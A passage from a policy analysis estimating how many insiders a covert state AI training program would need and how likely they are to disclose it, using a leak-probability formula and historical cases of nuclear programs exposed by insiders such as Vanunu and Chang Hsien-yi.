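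| **Total** | **390** | **180–330** | **1,050** | **205–410** |

Building a data center nearly triples the headcount but adds only 25 to 80 witting insiders. Most of the extra people are builders, who can finish a hall with heavy cooling and a large power supply without learning what will run in it. Until training began, the data center would look much the same from the inside as one built for lawful AI services or an ordinary government computing project.

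The core team is the biggest source of uncertainty about how many people would know the program's purpose. The lower figure of 135 assumes that half of its members could do their work without knowing. Nearly half of the people on the A.X K2 list worked on data, and someone who removes duplicate web pages from a collection of text doesn't need to know how large a model will be trained on it. But AI developers are used to discussing results with each other, and a team that stops doing so will probably work more slowly. The higher figure of 270 assumes that everyone on the core team works out what is going on, even if some of them believe the training run is legal.

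An AI program of this kind would have about as many witting insiders as the South African nuclear weapons program did in 1989. If it used an existing data center, about half or more of the people in it would know its purpose, as in the South African program. At a new site, the share would be between 20% and 39%.

The core team in the table may be too large or too small. If it had only the 43 people on the A.X K2 list, the total would fall to about 160 for an existing data center and 820 for a new one. If it had all 1,254 contributors to Gemini, the total would rise to about 1,370 and 2,030. A secret program would have good reason to stay near the lower end, since it could choose a modest goal and keep out anyone it didn't need. It is less clear whether a very small team could build a model as good as the best ones.

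### When a few hundred becomes thousands

"A few hundred" people is about right for the core team, or for a whole program that uses an existing data center of moderate size, but too low for a program that builds its own site. If construction work grows in proportion to the number of chips, a site with 15,000 chips would take about 1,500 builders, bringing the total headcount to roughly 2,000, and a site with 100,000 chips would take about 10,000 builders. Large projects probably need fewer builders per chip, so these figures may be too high, but a program with 100,000 chips would still involve thousands of people.

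Few of the people added to expand a secret training program would know the secret. Training on 15,000 chips does not require three times as many researchers as training on 5,000, and the number of officials might not change. The site would need more technicians and installers, some of whom might guess its purpose.

Sites with large workforces also tend to be the ones that inspectors can find without insiders' help. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites should detect the site with 15,000 chips before anyone on the construction crew discloses it. Under the same construction assumptions, a new site just below 10 megawatts, the threshold for reliable satellite detection, would involve at most about 1,500 people, and only a few hundred of them would be witting insiders.

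Spreading a training run over many sites would take more people than keeping it at one, as Rahman (2026) argues in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*.

The figures for the core team and the permanent staff assume that nobody leaves, so turnover would increase the total. If 10% of the core team left each year and were replaced, then after three years 351 people would have worked in a core team of 270. The Manhattan Project had far higher turnover, but people who leave an AI core team are likely to know much more than a construction worker at Hanford did.

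A program that trains one model and then stops could avoid most of this growth, but it would still have to keep the model secret. If the government uses the model widely, its users will also know that it exists. The headcounts in the table don't include these users, only the people needed to train the model. A few dozen trusted analysts might not change the risk much, but thousands of soldiers or officials could outnumber everyone who built the model.

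### How far automation could shrink the program

AI systems already do much of the core team's work at leading laboratories. Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI has also taken over preparing some training material. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes large automated pipelines that create data and set up the simulated environments in which the model practices tasks. In DeepSeek's first paper, by comparison, about a quarter of the people named were data annotators.

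People are still involved in most AI development work. At Google DeepMind, about 88% of code changes needed a human to steer or contribute, according to the Decrypt article. The company also reported no significant speed-up in its overall AI progress. Scher considers humans important to research at the leading companies.

The 88% figure doesn't mean that a laboratory needs 88% as many engineers. One code change may take a person a minute to approve, while another takes a week to get right. The size of the team depends on how much work still requires a person and on how much of that work each person can do with AI's help. In symbols,

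people needed = N × h ÷ s,

where N is the size of the team without AI, h is the share of the work that still involves a person, and s is how many times more of that work each person gets through. As a rough illustration, take DeepSeek-V4's 270 researchers and engineers as N and let 88% stand for h. DeepSeek's engineers presumably used AI tools already, so this probably overstates the possible savings.

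| Work per person, compared with no AI help | Core team | Headcount, existing data center | Headcount, new data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 238 | 358 | 1,018 |
| 3 times as much | 79 | 199 | 859 |
| 10 times as much | 24 | 144 | 804 |

Google's figures don't show that a tenfold gain is possible today. The last row is closer to what might happen if AI systems took over most research and engineering. Some jobs would also be hard to cover with so few people. A training run can fail at any hour, and if the program wants someone on duty at all times to decide what to do, that takes five of the 24 people. The program might let an AI system decide instead, but then it has to trust the system with a run that may have taken months.

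AI companies have not yet used automation to shrink their teams in this way. DeepSeek's list grew from 318 people to about 590 between V4 and V4.1-Flash, even as the company automated more of its data work. Because companies compete, they can use the labor that AI saves to attempt more. A secret program would have a stronger reason to stay small, but its leaders might also think they were in a race and decide that another hundred engineers were worth the added risk of exposure.

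A secret program would also need capable AI systems of its own. An American or Chinese company that provides AI over the internet could see at least some of what its customers ask for, so its service would be a poor choice for a foreign government's secret project. A state that already has a leading AI company could use that company's systems, but the employees who arranged access might become insiders too.

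Automation has had less effect on the support workforce, because people still lay the cables, replace failed equipment and guard the gate. Even with a core team of 24, a new site would still need about 800 people in total, only a quarter fewer than before.

The number of people who know the secret would fall much more. If all 24 members of the core team know the program's purpose and nothing else in the earlier table changes, the new site would have about 95 to 165 witting insiders instead of 205 to 410. An existing data center would have about 70 to 85 instead of 180 to 330. AI systems would have replaced the people most able to explain what the program was doing, though developers could train those systems to report violations themselves.

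If a program cut its core team from 270 people to 24, each remaining member would know more about it. A team of 270 can keep its data engineers away from the training results and tell few people where the model will go. In a team of 24, one person may have to oversee the data, read the test results and brief the officials, so a single defector could give outsiders a nearly complete account of the program.

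## Calculating the chance that someone talks

A short formula calculates the chance of exposure from the number of insiders, the number of years they have to keep quiet, and how likely each one is to talk. It shows when a small workforce greatly reduces that chance and when it hardly does. The result is very sensitive to how likely each person is to talk, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

### The formula

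Let N be the number of insiders, T the number of years they hold the secret, and r the disclosure rate, which is the chance that one insider reveals the secret in one year. To start with, assume that r is the same for every insider and every year, and that nobody's decision to talk affects anyone else's.

It is easiest to begin with the chance that everyone keeps quiet. On any one day, an insider talks with a chance of about r ÷ 365 and keeps quiet with a chance of about 1 − r ÷ 365. Keeping quiet for T years means doing this 365 × T times in a row, and the chance of that is

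(1 − r ÷ 365)^(365 × T) ≈ exp(−r × T).

Here exp(−x) stands for e^(−x), where e is about 2.718. If N people all have to keep quiet independently, their chances multiply, which gives exp(−N × r × T). In every other case at least one person talks, so

chance of at least one disclosure = 1 − exp(−N × r × T).

N × T is the program's total person-years. The formula gives the same result for 100 people who keep a secret for ten years as for 1,000 people who keep it for one. Multiplying the person-years by r gives the expected number of disclosures.

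The table below assumes a five-year program and a disclosure rate of 1 in 10,000 people a year, which is only an illustration.

| Insiders | Average number of disclosures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 100,000 | 50 | Almost 100% |

When the risk of exposure is small, cutting the number of insiders from 100 to 10 cuts the risk to a tenth. The number of insiders hardly matters when the risk is large. Cutting it from 100,000 to 10,000 prevents 45 disclosures, but the remaining five are more than enough to expose the program. A state therefore gains most from a smaller workforce if its program was already likely to stay secret.

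### A rate from three scandals

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) estimated the disclosure rate from three American scandals. He wanted to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the belief that NASA faked the Moon landings, by calculating how long so many people could have kept quiet.

The first scandal was PRISM, an internet surveillance program run by the US National Security Agency (NSA), which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis until Peter Buxtun exposed it in 1972. The third was the FBI's use of unsound forensic methods, which Frederic Whitehurst made public in 1998.

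| Scandal | People counted | Years kept secret | Disclosure rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

For each case, Grimes assumed that the secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, then solved for the rate that would make the odds exactly even. For his main results he used the lowest of the three rates, 4.09 in a million a year, or about 1 in 244,000, to be generous to the conspirators.

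At that rate, a Moon hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would have a 95% chance of failing within 3.7 years. The 22,000 staff of the US Centers for Disease Control and the World Health Organization could hide a danger in vaccines for about 35 years before the risk got that high. Grimes also calculated that, to keep the chance of failure to 5% or less, a secret could be shared by at most about 2,500 people for five years, 628 for 20 years or 125 for a century, which is roughly 12,500 person-years in each case. He concluded that when conspiracies do stay secret, it is probably because few people know about them rather than because those people are unusually discreet.

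Grimes's equation differs slightly from the formula derived here because he uses the chance of at least one leak in a year as if it were the average number of leaks in a year. Since a chance can't be more than 1, his model never allows an average of more than one leak a year. No conspiracy in the model can therefore reach a 95% chance of failure in less than about three years, however many people it involves. For programs with a few thousand insiders, the two equations give almost the same answer.

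In March 2016, *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed a different mistake. The original equation multiplied the time elapsed by the current risk of a leak, which works only if the number of conspirators stays the same. In an example where the conspirators gradually died, the chance that the secret had come out rose to 38% after 29 years and then fell, which is impossible because an exposed secret stays exposed. The corrected equation adds up the risk over time, so the chance never falls. The results for the Moon landings and vaccines did not change because they assumed a constant number of people.

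### How far to trust the rate

Readers objected to the paper within days. In *Reader Comments* (2016) on the website of PLOS ONE, which published the paper, one reader argued that without the faulty equations only a standard probability curve remained, with "completely unsupportable" input values. Richard Tol added that the statistician David Cox had already published models with changing risks in 1972. A comparison of nuclear and AI programs needs only a standard curve, so the lack of originality does no harm here, but the input values are a real problem.

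All three of the secrets Grimes used came out, which makes insiders look more talkative than they are. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail*, a philosophical critique that calls the study seriously flawed, objects mainly that it's hard to know how many conspiracies succeed. Suppose that for every secret like PRISM, nine others involving as many people stayed secret for just as long. There would then be one disclosure in ten times as many person-years, so the rate would be a tenth of Grimes's figure.

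Counting every employee as an insider lowers the estimated rate at which each insider talks. Grimes's figure of 30,000 for PRISM is the NSA's whole staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about the program. It may not include Snowden, who was a contractor. For Tuskegee, Grimes used the current number of officers in the entire Public Health Service because he could not find historical figures. For the FBI, he counted all 500 forensic staff, although only 28 people did the hair analysis at the center of the scandal. With 28 insiders, his method gives a rate of about 1 in 230 a year, over a thousand times the one he used. That is probably too high, because Whitehurst's complaints went well beyond hair analysis.

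Grimes acknowledges both problems. He expects that his generous headcounts more than make up for the bias from using exposed secrets, so that the true rate is usually higher than 4 in a million. He may be right, but this is a guess, because nobody has measured either error.

Even with exact headcounts, the estimates would be very uncertain, because each scandal supplies only one waiting time. If 30,000 people kept PRISM secret for exactly six years, a standard 95% confidence interval for the rate would still run from about 1 in 7 million to about 1 in 49,000. Snowden's leak could have come unusually early or unusually late for a program of that size.

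The model also assumes that a single leak is enough to expose a program. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors before the public learned of the FBI's problems, and people had raised ethical questions about Tuskegee in the mid-1960s. To predict exposure, r has to be the rate of disclosures that reach outsiders and are believed. If only one disclosure in three meets both conditions, the effective rate is a third as high.

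### Dimona and an AI program compared

Israel's nuclear site at Dimona had 2,700 employees by the usual count, and 20 years is a round figure for how long it had been in operation when Vanunu spoke in 1986. That makes 54,000 person-years, ignoring changes in staff. A secret AI program with 300 insiders that lasts two years has only 600. At Grimes's rate, the chance of a disclosure is

1 − exp(−54,000 × 0.00000409) ≈ 20% for Dimona and

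1 − exp(−600 × 0.00000409) ≈ 0.25% for the AI program.

The AI program's risk is about an eightieth of Dimona's. Since the rate is so uncertain, it also helps to calculate what rate would give even odds of a disclosure. That rate is 0.693 divided by the number of person-years, because exp(−0.693) is one half. It works out to a yearly chance of about 1 in 870 that each AI insider talks, compared with 1 in 78,000 at Dimona.

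The table repeats both calculations, counting different groups of people. Machon 2 is the building at Dimona where Vanunu worked, and it had a staff of about 150. An AI headcount of 3,000 is roughly what the earlier estimates imply for everyone involved in building and running a new site with 25,000 chips.

| Program and people counted | People | Years | Person-years | Chance at Grimes's rate | Yearly rate for even odds |
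|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimona, all employees | 2,700 | 20 | 54,000 | 20% | 1 in 78,000 |
| Dimona, Machon 2 only | 150 | 20 | 3,000 | 1.2% | 1 in 4,300 |
| AI program, witting insiders | 300 | 2 | 600 | 0.25% | 1 in 870 |
| AI program, everyone at a large new site | 3,000 | 2 | 6,000 | 2.4% | 1 in 8,700 |

An analyst can reverse the comparison by changing who is counted in N. Counting all of Dimona's employees but only the AI program's witting insiders gives Dimona 90 times as many person-years. Counting only Machon 2 at Dimona but including every electrician in the AI program gives the AI program twice as many person-years as Dimona, which makes the AI program look riskier.

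It seems fairest to count only witting insiders on both sides. Machon 2 then has half as many people as the AI program but five times as many person-years. The AI program's advantage comes entirely from finishing in two years instead of 20. The advantage would be larger if the count included Israel's weapon designers, but there is no figure for them.

Grimes's rate is not well suited to a count of insiders who know the secret, because it is an average over thousands of employees who had nothing to reveal. If 1% of the NSA's staff knew about PRISM (an invented figure), the same calculation would give a rate of about 1 in 2,400 a year for each person who knew. The 300 AI insiders would then have a 22% chance of exposing their program within two years, and Machon 2's staff would have a 71% chance over 20. The 0.25% result therefore greatly understates the risk for a state that plans to cheat,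 unless people on secret AI teams are far more discreet than this rate implies.

### How long the secret has to last

Insiders can still reveal a training run after it ends, so the risk lasts longer than the roughly two years that planning and carrying out the run may take. Suppose the state spends a year acquiring chips before those two years, then uses the model in secret for another five. If 300 people know throughout, the total is 2,400 person-years, four times as many as before, and a rate of only 1 in 3,500 per person per year gives even odds of a disclosure.

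Staff turnover adds to this because former members can also talk. At the 10% a year assumed earlier, a core team of 270 accumulates 810 person-years of current staff over three years, and former members add about 120 more. Their share grows as the program gets older. Over ten years, the same team would accumulate 2,700 person-years of current staff and 1,350 of former staff.

An inspector who wants to stop a training run needs a disclosure early enough to act on, and one in the last month probably comes too late. Suppose that other governments need six months to check a report and agree on a response. Only disclosures in the first 18 months of a two-year program would then help, which leaves 450 person-years and raises the disclosure rate needed for even odds to 1 in 650 per person-year. The same delay would be a much smaller share of a nuclear program that takes a decade to produce a bomb.

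A late disclosure can still be useful, since governments could punish the state for the violation or demand that it delete the model. Whether that helps depends on what the state has already done with the model. When a nuclear program is disclosed late, there is at least some equipment left to dismantle.

### Unequal people and shared shocks

Insiders are not equally likely to talk. If their rates differ but stay constant, the formula still works with r as the average, though a few people can account for most of the risk. Suppose that 299 members of an AI program each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of talking in a year, while one member has a 1 in 10 chance. The risk over two years is about 19%. If the state leaves that one person out, the risk falls to 0.6%. In this case, careful vetting would reduce the risk more than cutting the team in half at random.

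Small programs are also more likely to contain no such person. If one potential recruit in a thousand is this talkative and vetting can't identify them, a team of 300 has a 74% chance of including none, compared with 7% for a workforce of 2,700. A small program's leaders therefore wouldn't know whether their program was quite safe or at serious risk of exposure.

The assumption that insiders decide independently is more doubtful. They work in the same place, hear the same news and may all become alarmed at once, for instance if a test shows that the model is dangerous. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of an event that gives each insider a 1% chance of talking. With 300 insiders, such an event leads to at least one disclosure 95% of the time, and with 2,700 it almost always does. Over two years, the risk from these events is 9.3% for the smaller group and 9.8% for the larger one. Having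 nine times as many insiders adds only half a percentage point because the risk depends mostly on whether the event happens.

Duration matters much more in this case. Over 20 years, the group of 2,700 would have a 64% chance of exposure from such events. A short program has less time for one to occur, although an AI program could easily have a higher chance of one each year than a nuclear plant that does the same work for decades. A shared event, such as a war or the arrest of a colleague who talked, could also make people less likely to talk.

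A purge is a shared shock that the state causes itself. It leaves fewer people who can talk, but Grimes expects that removing insiders quickly would cause panic and division among the rest. He models a group that halves every five years while each remaining member's disclosure rate doubles. In this model, the purge does not reduce the expected number of leaks, because the higher disclosure rate offsets the smaller group.

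Uncertainty about the rate has a similar effect on the comparison. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, and is the same for both programs. The AI program's risk is then either 45% or 0.06%, an average of about 23%. Dimona's is either almost 100% or 5%, an average of about 53%. Dimona's average risk is therefore only a little more than twice as high, although it has 90 times as many person-years. Its risk is more than 80 times the AI program's if insiders rarely talk, but only about twice as high if they often do.

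### Recruiting one person on purpose

The formula describes people who come forward by themselves or let something slip. A foreign intelligence service goes looking for them, and it needs only one who is well placed. If it can approach k insiders and each approach has a chance q of success, the chance that at least one says yes is

1 − (1 − q)^k.

This expression does not include N, so with five approaches and a 10% chance of success each time, the service finds a source 41% of the time whether the program has 300 insiders or 2,700. These figures are made up, but they show how recruitment can narrow the gap in risk between a large program and a small one. If the two risks are independent, combining this 41% with the earlier results at Grimes's rate gives a total risk of about 41% for the AI program and about 53% for Dimona.

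The size of the program could still affect k and q. A large program gives the service more people to choose from, and some of them will be in debt or angry with their boss. But in a small program, a successful approach to almost anyone on the core team would reveal a lot. The service may also find the right people more easily in AI, since they appear on contributor lists, and a researcher who suddenly stops publishing is a reasonable target. However, a state can watch 300 people much more closely than 2,700, which would make each approach riskier.

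Spy services may come to rely more on recruited sources. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article on the CIA's website, argues that AI will make technical spying cheap but also create a flood of disinformation and noise, making human sources more important. It also notes that adversaries could use AI to predict where intelligence officers will operate. It is hard to say which effect would matter more in a country that already watches its AI researchers.

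### Published odds of finding a covert AI project

Other published estimates are mostly about hidden chips. In July 2026, Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors released the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay AI far more capable than people until 2040. Both countries track down their chips and move them to data centers that the other can inspect. A supplement, "Covert AI Projects", covers the possibility that one country cheats.

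The supplement estimates with 80% confidence that China could secretly acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power, according to a passage that a commenter quotes under the group's follow-up post, *Additional research for Plan A*. The estimate assumes that China diverts chips competently, starting a year before the agreement, and that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently but never gets unambiguous evidence of the violation. The middle estimate was equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s. One of the scenario's authors added that this figure does not account for detection, which presumably means the chance of finding the project once the chips are running.

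These figures describe how much hardware a state could hide. They include no headcount or disclosure rate, so they cannot show how likely an insider is to expose the project. Insiders could still affect the figures, because a defector from the group that diverts the chips might supply the unambiguous evidence. The post also says that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

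In an online discussion of the scenario, one of its authors said that the AI Futures Project combines a model of secret sites with a model of AI progress. The author thought it was not obvious whether a hidden project with 100,000 chips would gain a serious advantage under a different policy, in which governments dismantle the factories that make AI chips. A reader who favored that policy put the chance that espionage would uncover such a project at over 70%.

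The reader gave no calculation for the 70% estimate, which covers every kind of espionage, including hacking. If insiders coming forward independently accounted for all of that risk, each insider in a program with 600 person-years would need about a 1 in 500 chance of disclosing the secret each year, about 490 times Grimes's rate. The estimate is more plausible if most of the risk comes from intelligence services actively searching for the program, or from shocks that affect many insiders at once.

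The covert project that worries the AI Futures Project is also much larger and slower than the one compared with Dimona. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by Scott Alexander, who helped write some of the scenario, estimates that 1.5% of chips might stay hidden. It reports the group's calculation that a project with this much computing power, equal to 1.5 million H100s, would need more than a decade to give a country a decisive advantage. That is 300 times the computing power of the 5,000-chip site. If even 3,000 people had to keep such a project secret for ten years, the total would be 30,000 person-years, more than half of Dimona's. The chance of a leak would then be about 50% if each person had a 1 in 43,000 chance of disclosing the project each year.

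## How insiders exposed nuclear programs

A single insider with good access can expose a nuclear weapons program, even one that employs thousands of people. Vanunu did so at Dimona, and Chang Hsien-yi, a senior scientist in Taiwan, gave the United States the evidence it needed to shut down Taiwan's program. Foreign governments already suspected both programs before the two men told outsiders more about them. Cases in which an insider revealed a program that no foreign government had noticed are much harder to find.

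### Vanunu at Dimona

Vanunu worked at Dimona as a technician from November 1976 to October 1985, according to Glaser and Miller. In Machon 2 he worked on plutonium separation and on enriching lithium to make tritium, a form of hydrogen that makes a nuclear explosion more powerful. He became a shift manager, so he probably saw more of how the stages fitted together than most technicians did.

Vetting only helps if the state acts on what it finds. Dimona's security staff knew about Mordechai Vanunu's politics. He was studying philosophy part-time at the university in Beersheba, where he campaigned for Arab students, and the journalist Peter Hounam reported that security officers had become worried about his contacts with students from the West Bank. Dimona's head of security questioned him in May 1984 and warned him not to disclose anything. Security staff questioned him twice more that summer,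 but he kept his access for over another year.

Accounts differ on how Vanunu left his job at Dimona. Hounam reported that he lost it in the mass layoff of November 1985. In another version, he was laid off early in 1985, won his job back through his trade union, and resigned in October because his superiors kept trying to move him to less sensitive work. If the second version is right, he took his photographs after Dimona had already tried to lay him off.

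Mordechai Vanunu smuggled a camera into Machon 2, part of Israel's Dimona nuclear site, and took about 60 pictures of the equipment and of models of weapon components. In January 1986, he left Israel with the pictures on a boat to Greece. He then traveled through Asia to Sydney, where Oscar Guerrero, a Colombian freelance journalist, persuaded him to sell his story. Guerrero failed to interest *Newsweek*, then approached the *Sunday Times*, which sent its reporter Peter Hounam to Australia.

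Vanunu's motive was the main dispute at his trial. The prosecutor tried to prove that he had sold secrets for profit after losing his job, while his lawyer said he had acted only out of moral indignation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israeli Sirens Drown Out a Handcuffed Vanunu*. Hounam agreed with the lawyer in Eurozine's *Mordechai Vanunu* (2004), writing that Vanunu was alarmed by the number and sophistication of the weapons and because Israel's parliament and public knew nothing about them. Hounam doubts that Vanunu would have spoken if Dimona had made only a handful of bombs. The two explanations could both be true, since a person can be angry about a layoff and also believe that the public should know.

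### Checking the story, and the abduction

The *Sunday Times* feared a hoax because it had published forged Hitler diaries three years earlier. Hounam questioned Vanunu for 12 days in Australia, and the newspaper then spent some weeks checking his information with nuclear scientists, according to Press Gazette, a British journalism trade publication. Theodore Taylor, who had designed American nuclear weapons, studied the photographs and a transcript. Frank Barnaby, a physicist who had worked at Britain's weapons laboratory, interviewed Vanunu to look for scientific mistakes and found his account convincing. Another reporter went to Israel and found people who recognized Vanunu.

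Much of his credibility came from dull details that would have been hard to invent. Vanunu said that liquid flowed through one part of the plant at an average of 35 liters an hour, that each liter contained 170 to 180 milligrams of plutonium, and that the plant ran around the clock for 242 days a year. Glaser and Miller multiply these figures:

35 liters × 0.175 grams × 24 hours × 242 days ≈ 35,600 grams, or about 36 kilograms of plutonium a year.

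The *Sunday Times* used a slightly higher figure of 40 kilograms, which it said was enough for ten bombs a year. Physicists could roughly estimate how many warheads Israel owned from the instrument readings Vanunu remembered from his work as a technician, so he didn't need to know the number himself.

The checks also gave Israel time to react. By 7 September, two Israeli security officers had visited one of Vanunu's brothers and told him that Vanunu was talking to a British newspaper. Guerrero had reportedly gone to the Israeli consulate in August, hoping for money. In London, Vanunu grew restless and annoyed that the newspaper kept postponing the story, and he began to go out alone. He met a woman who called herself Cindy and said she was an American tourist. She worked for Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Mossad wanted to avoid an operation on British soil, so on 30 September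 she flew with him to Rome, where Mossad agents overpowered him, drugged him and took him to Israel by sea.

The newspaper's editors therefore had to decide whether to publish without their only witness. In *Mordechai Vanunu*, an account on his website, Hounam describes a meeting on 4 October at which department heads argued for delaying or dropping the story. The editor, Andrew Neil, chose to publish the next day. Israel had caught Vanunu five days before publication, but the *Sunday Times* already had the photographs and weeks of notes. If Vanunu had had only his memory to offer and Mossad had reached him in Sydney, there might have been no story.

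An Israeli court tried Vanunu behind closed doors for treason and espionage and sentenced him to 18 years. He spent more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. When he asked to leave the country after his release in 2004, the High Court ruled that he was still a threat to national security, according to Dawn's *whistleblower vanunu loses bid to leave israel*. In September 2026, he still could not leave Israel or speak to foreigners, Xanthe Hall (2026) reports in *40 years later*. Other Dimona workers could see what happened to him, which may have kept some of them quiet.

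### What Vanunu added

Foreign governments had known about Dimona for a quarter of a century. In 1960, American diplomats in an Israeli helicopter asked about the construction site, and their Israeli escort told them it was a textile factory, according to CNN's *60 years of denial about Israel’s nuclear weapons program* (2026). US intelligence worked out the truth within months. Declassified documents published by the National Security Archive, a research group, suggest that Washington missed earlier warning signs and could have known sooner.

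American inspectors who visited Dimona never found the underground plutonium plant. CNN cites a 2024 Israeli documentary in which a former intelligence chief says, in recorded interviews, that officials hid it by walling off the elevator before the inspectors arrived. Vanunu had worked on the floors the elevator led to.

*Israel's nuclear ambiguity* (1987), an article from Tel Aviv University, judged Mordechai Vanunu's revelations "not entirely new" but noted that, unlike earlier reports, they came from an identifiable source. Using his information, scientists advising the *Sunday Times* calculated that Israel had built between 100 and 200 weapons, about ten times the previous estimate. The newspaper also reported that Israel had almost certainly begun making thermonuclear weapons, which are far more powerful.

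The estimate of 100 to 200 warheads in 1986 was probably too high. Kristensen and Korda, in *Israeli nuclear forces*, put the stockpile at around 90 warheads in January 2024, though they note that some analysts have suggested up to 300. Israel National News' *Study* (2026) reports a new estimate of about 90. Unless Israel has dismantled weapons since 1986, a stockpile of about 90 is hard to reconcile with the earlier estimate.

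Glaser and Miller looked into where the 1986 calculation might have gone wrong. To make 36 kilograms of plutonium a year, Dimona's reactor would have had to run at about 140 megawatts, more than five times its declared power of 26 megawatts. Satellite photographs show no extra cooling towers, although Israel could have upgraded the existing ones from inside. Vanunu may have seen the plant while it was working through a backlog of old fuel, but he was there for eight years, a long time for that to take. Glaser and Miller estimate that Israel had made about 800 kilograms of plutonium by 2010, enough for 160 weapons. Vanunu was honest and had good access, but his account still left the size of the arsenal uncertain by a factor of two or more.

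Vanunu's disclosure didn't stop Israel's program either. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Vanunu Affair* says most Western governments chose not to press Israel on nuclear weapons while they were pressing it to give up territory to the Palestinians. It adds that higher estimates of the arsenal strengthened Israel's deterrent. Israel still neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons.

### Chang Hsien-yi and the CIA

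Chang was a colonel and deputy director of the Institute of Nuclear Energy Research, the laboratory responsible for Taiwan's nuclear weapons program. He had joined the program in the late 1960s, studied nuclear engineering in Tennessee, and led work on computer codes that simulated nuclear explosions. *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*, Cheung's 2025 interview with Chang, describes his slow recruitment by the CIA. In 1969 or 1970, a man who said he worked for a nuclear power company invited Chang to lunch, and Chang turned him down. He realized only years later that the man was from the CIA. When the agency approached him again in 1980, he agreed to talk and took a lie-detector test. He became a regular informant in 1984.

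For the next four years, he met a CIA officer every few months in safehouses around Taipei. The officer asked him to confirm intelligence from other sources, describe recent projects and photograph sensitive documents. Taiwan's government apparently noticed nothing, so he could keep reporting on new work, which Vanunu could not do once he had left Dimona.

Chang says he feared war with China, whose leader had warned that it would respond with force if Taiwan acquired nuclear weapons. The Chernobyl disaster in 1986 made him more certain. He told an audience in Taipei that he had worried about "ambitious politicians" using the weapons, according to the Taipei Times (2017). But in the BBC's *The man who helped prevent a nuclear crisis* (2017), he said he agreed mainly because the Americans went to great lengths to assure him that they would keep him safe. Chang gave all of these explanations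 decades later, and many people in Taiwan consider him a traitor.

Military officials needed permission to leave Taiwan, so his escape took planning. On 8 January 1988, his wife took their three children to Japan for what she thought was a holiday. He flew out the next day on a false passport from the CIA. According to a National Security Archive account, the United States removed him partly because his information had become specific enough for Taiwanese investigators to trace it to him. A recruited source therefore faces more risk as his reports become more useful.

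American officials had suspected Taiwan of seeking nuclear weapons long before they recruited Chang. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* records that they protested in 1976 about Taiwan's interest in extracting plutonium, and that inspectors found suspicious activity at Chang's institute in 1977. In 1978, a US team picked up signs of a secret enrichment program. West German diplomats and members of Taiwan's elite were also passing on information, according to another National Security Archive account. But Washington lacked evidence that Taiwan couldn't explain away with its plausible cover story of civilian research.

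Taipei newspapers reported that Chang might have fled with confidential blueprints, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988), but Chang told the BBC that he took no documents. He said the Americans already had the evidence and "just needed someone" to corroborate it.

Within a month of Chang's departure, the United States persuaded Taiwan to end the program. American specialists then dismantled a plutonium separation plant and oversaw the removal of spent fuel. According to the BBC, Taiwan may have been only a year or two from a bomb. Taiwan's president had died a few days after Chang left, and his successor was easier to deal with. Taiwan also depended on the United States for its security, so Washington could make threats that nobody was prepared to make against Israel.

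### Hussein Kamel and Iraq's documents

Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, had run the country's military industries, including its nuclear weapons program, since the late 1980s. On 8 August 1995, he drove to Jordan with his brother and their wives, both daughters of Saddam. Kamel had been losing a power struggle with Saddam's elder son and hoped to replace Saddam himself, and conscience seems to have played little part in his decision to leave.

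United Nations inspectors had by then spent four years in Iraq and had dismantled most of what they knew about. The Iraqi government invited the chief inspector, Rolf Ekéus, to Baghdad, blamed Kamel for hiding information, and directed the inspectors to a chicken farm that held more than half a million pages of documents. It also admitted that after invading Kuwait in 1990 it had started a crash program to make a bomb from reactor fuel that was under international inspection. The government made these disclosures before Ekéus interviewed Kamel in Amman on 22 August, without knowing what Kamel would add.

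Iraq itself disclosed the most useful information, which it had been trying to keep secret, because it expected Kamel to reveal it anyway. Kamel had run the whole program, so Iraq's leaders had to assume he could expose anything they were still hiding. A technician's escape might not have frightened them as much.

In the interview, Kamel said that after the 1991 Gulf War Iraq had destroyed all its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its missiles on his orders, but had kept designs and documents. Iraq had never finished a nuclear weapon, so the nuclear items destroyed can only have been parts and equipment. The inspectors kept the interview confidential. In 2002, when the US government was making its case for invading Iraq, Vice President Dick Cheney cited Kamel's defection as proof that defectors often revealed more than inspections did. He didn't mention that Kamel had said the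 weapons were gone. *Newsweek* reported Kamel's statement in early 2003, a few weeks before the invasion. American investigators later found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear program had ended in 1991.

Kamel did not live to see any of this. He returned to Iraq in February 1996 after Saddam promised to pardon him, and members of his clan killed him within days.

### Fuchs, Hall and a secret that reached one government

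Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall told the Soviet Union about the Manhattan Project but kept the secret from everyone else. Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain from the Nazis. He joined Britain's atomic bomb research in 1941 and within months offered information to Soviet intelligence through a German communist he knew in Britain. Britain later sent him to the United States to work on the Manhattan Project, where he passed documents to a Soviet courier. Hall graduated from Harvard at 18 and went to Los Alamos in early 1944. That October, while on leave in New York, he found a Soviet representative and offered to help.

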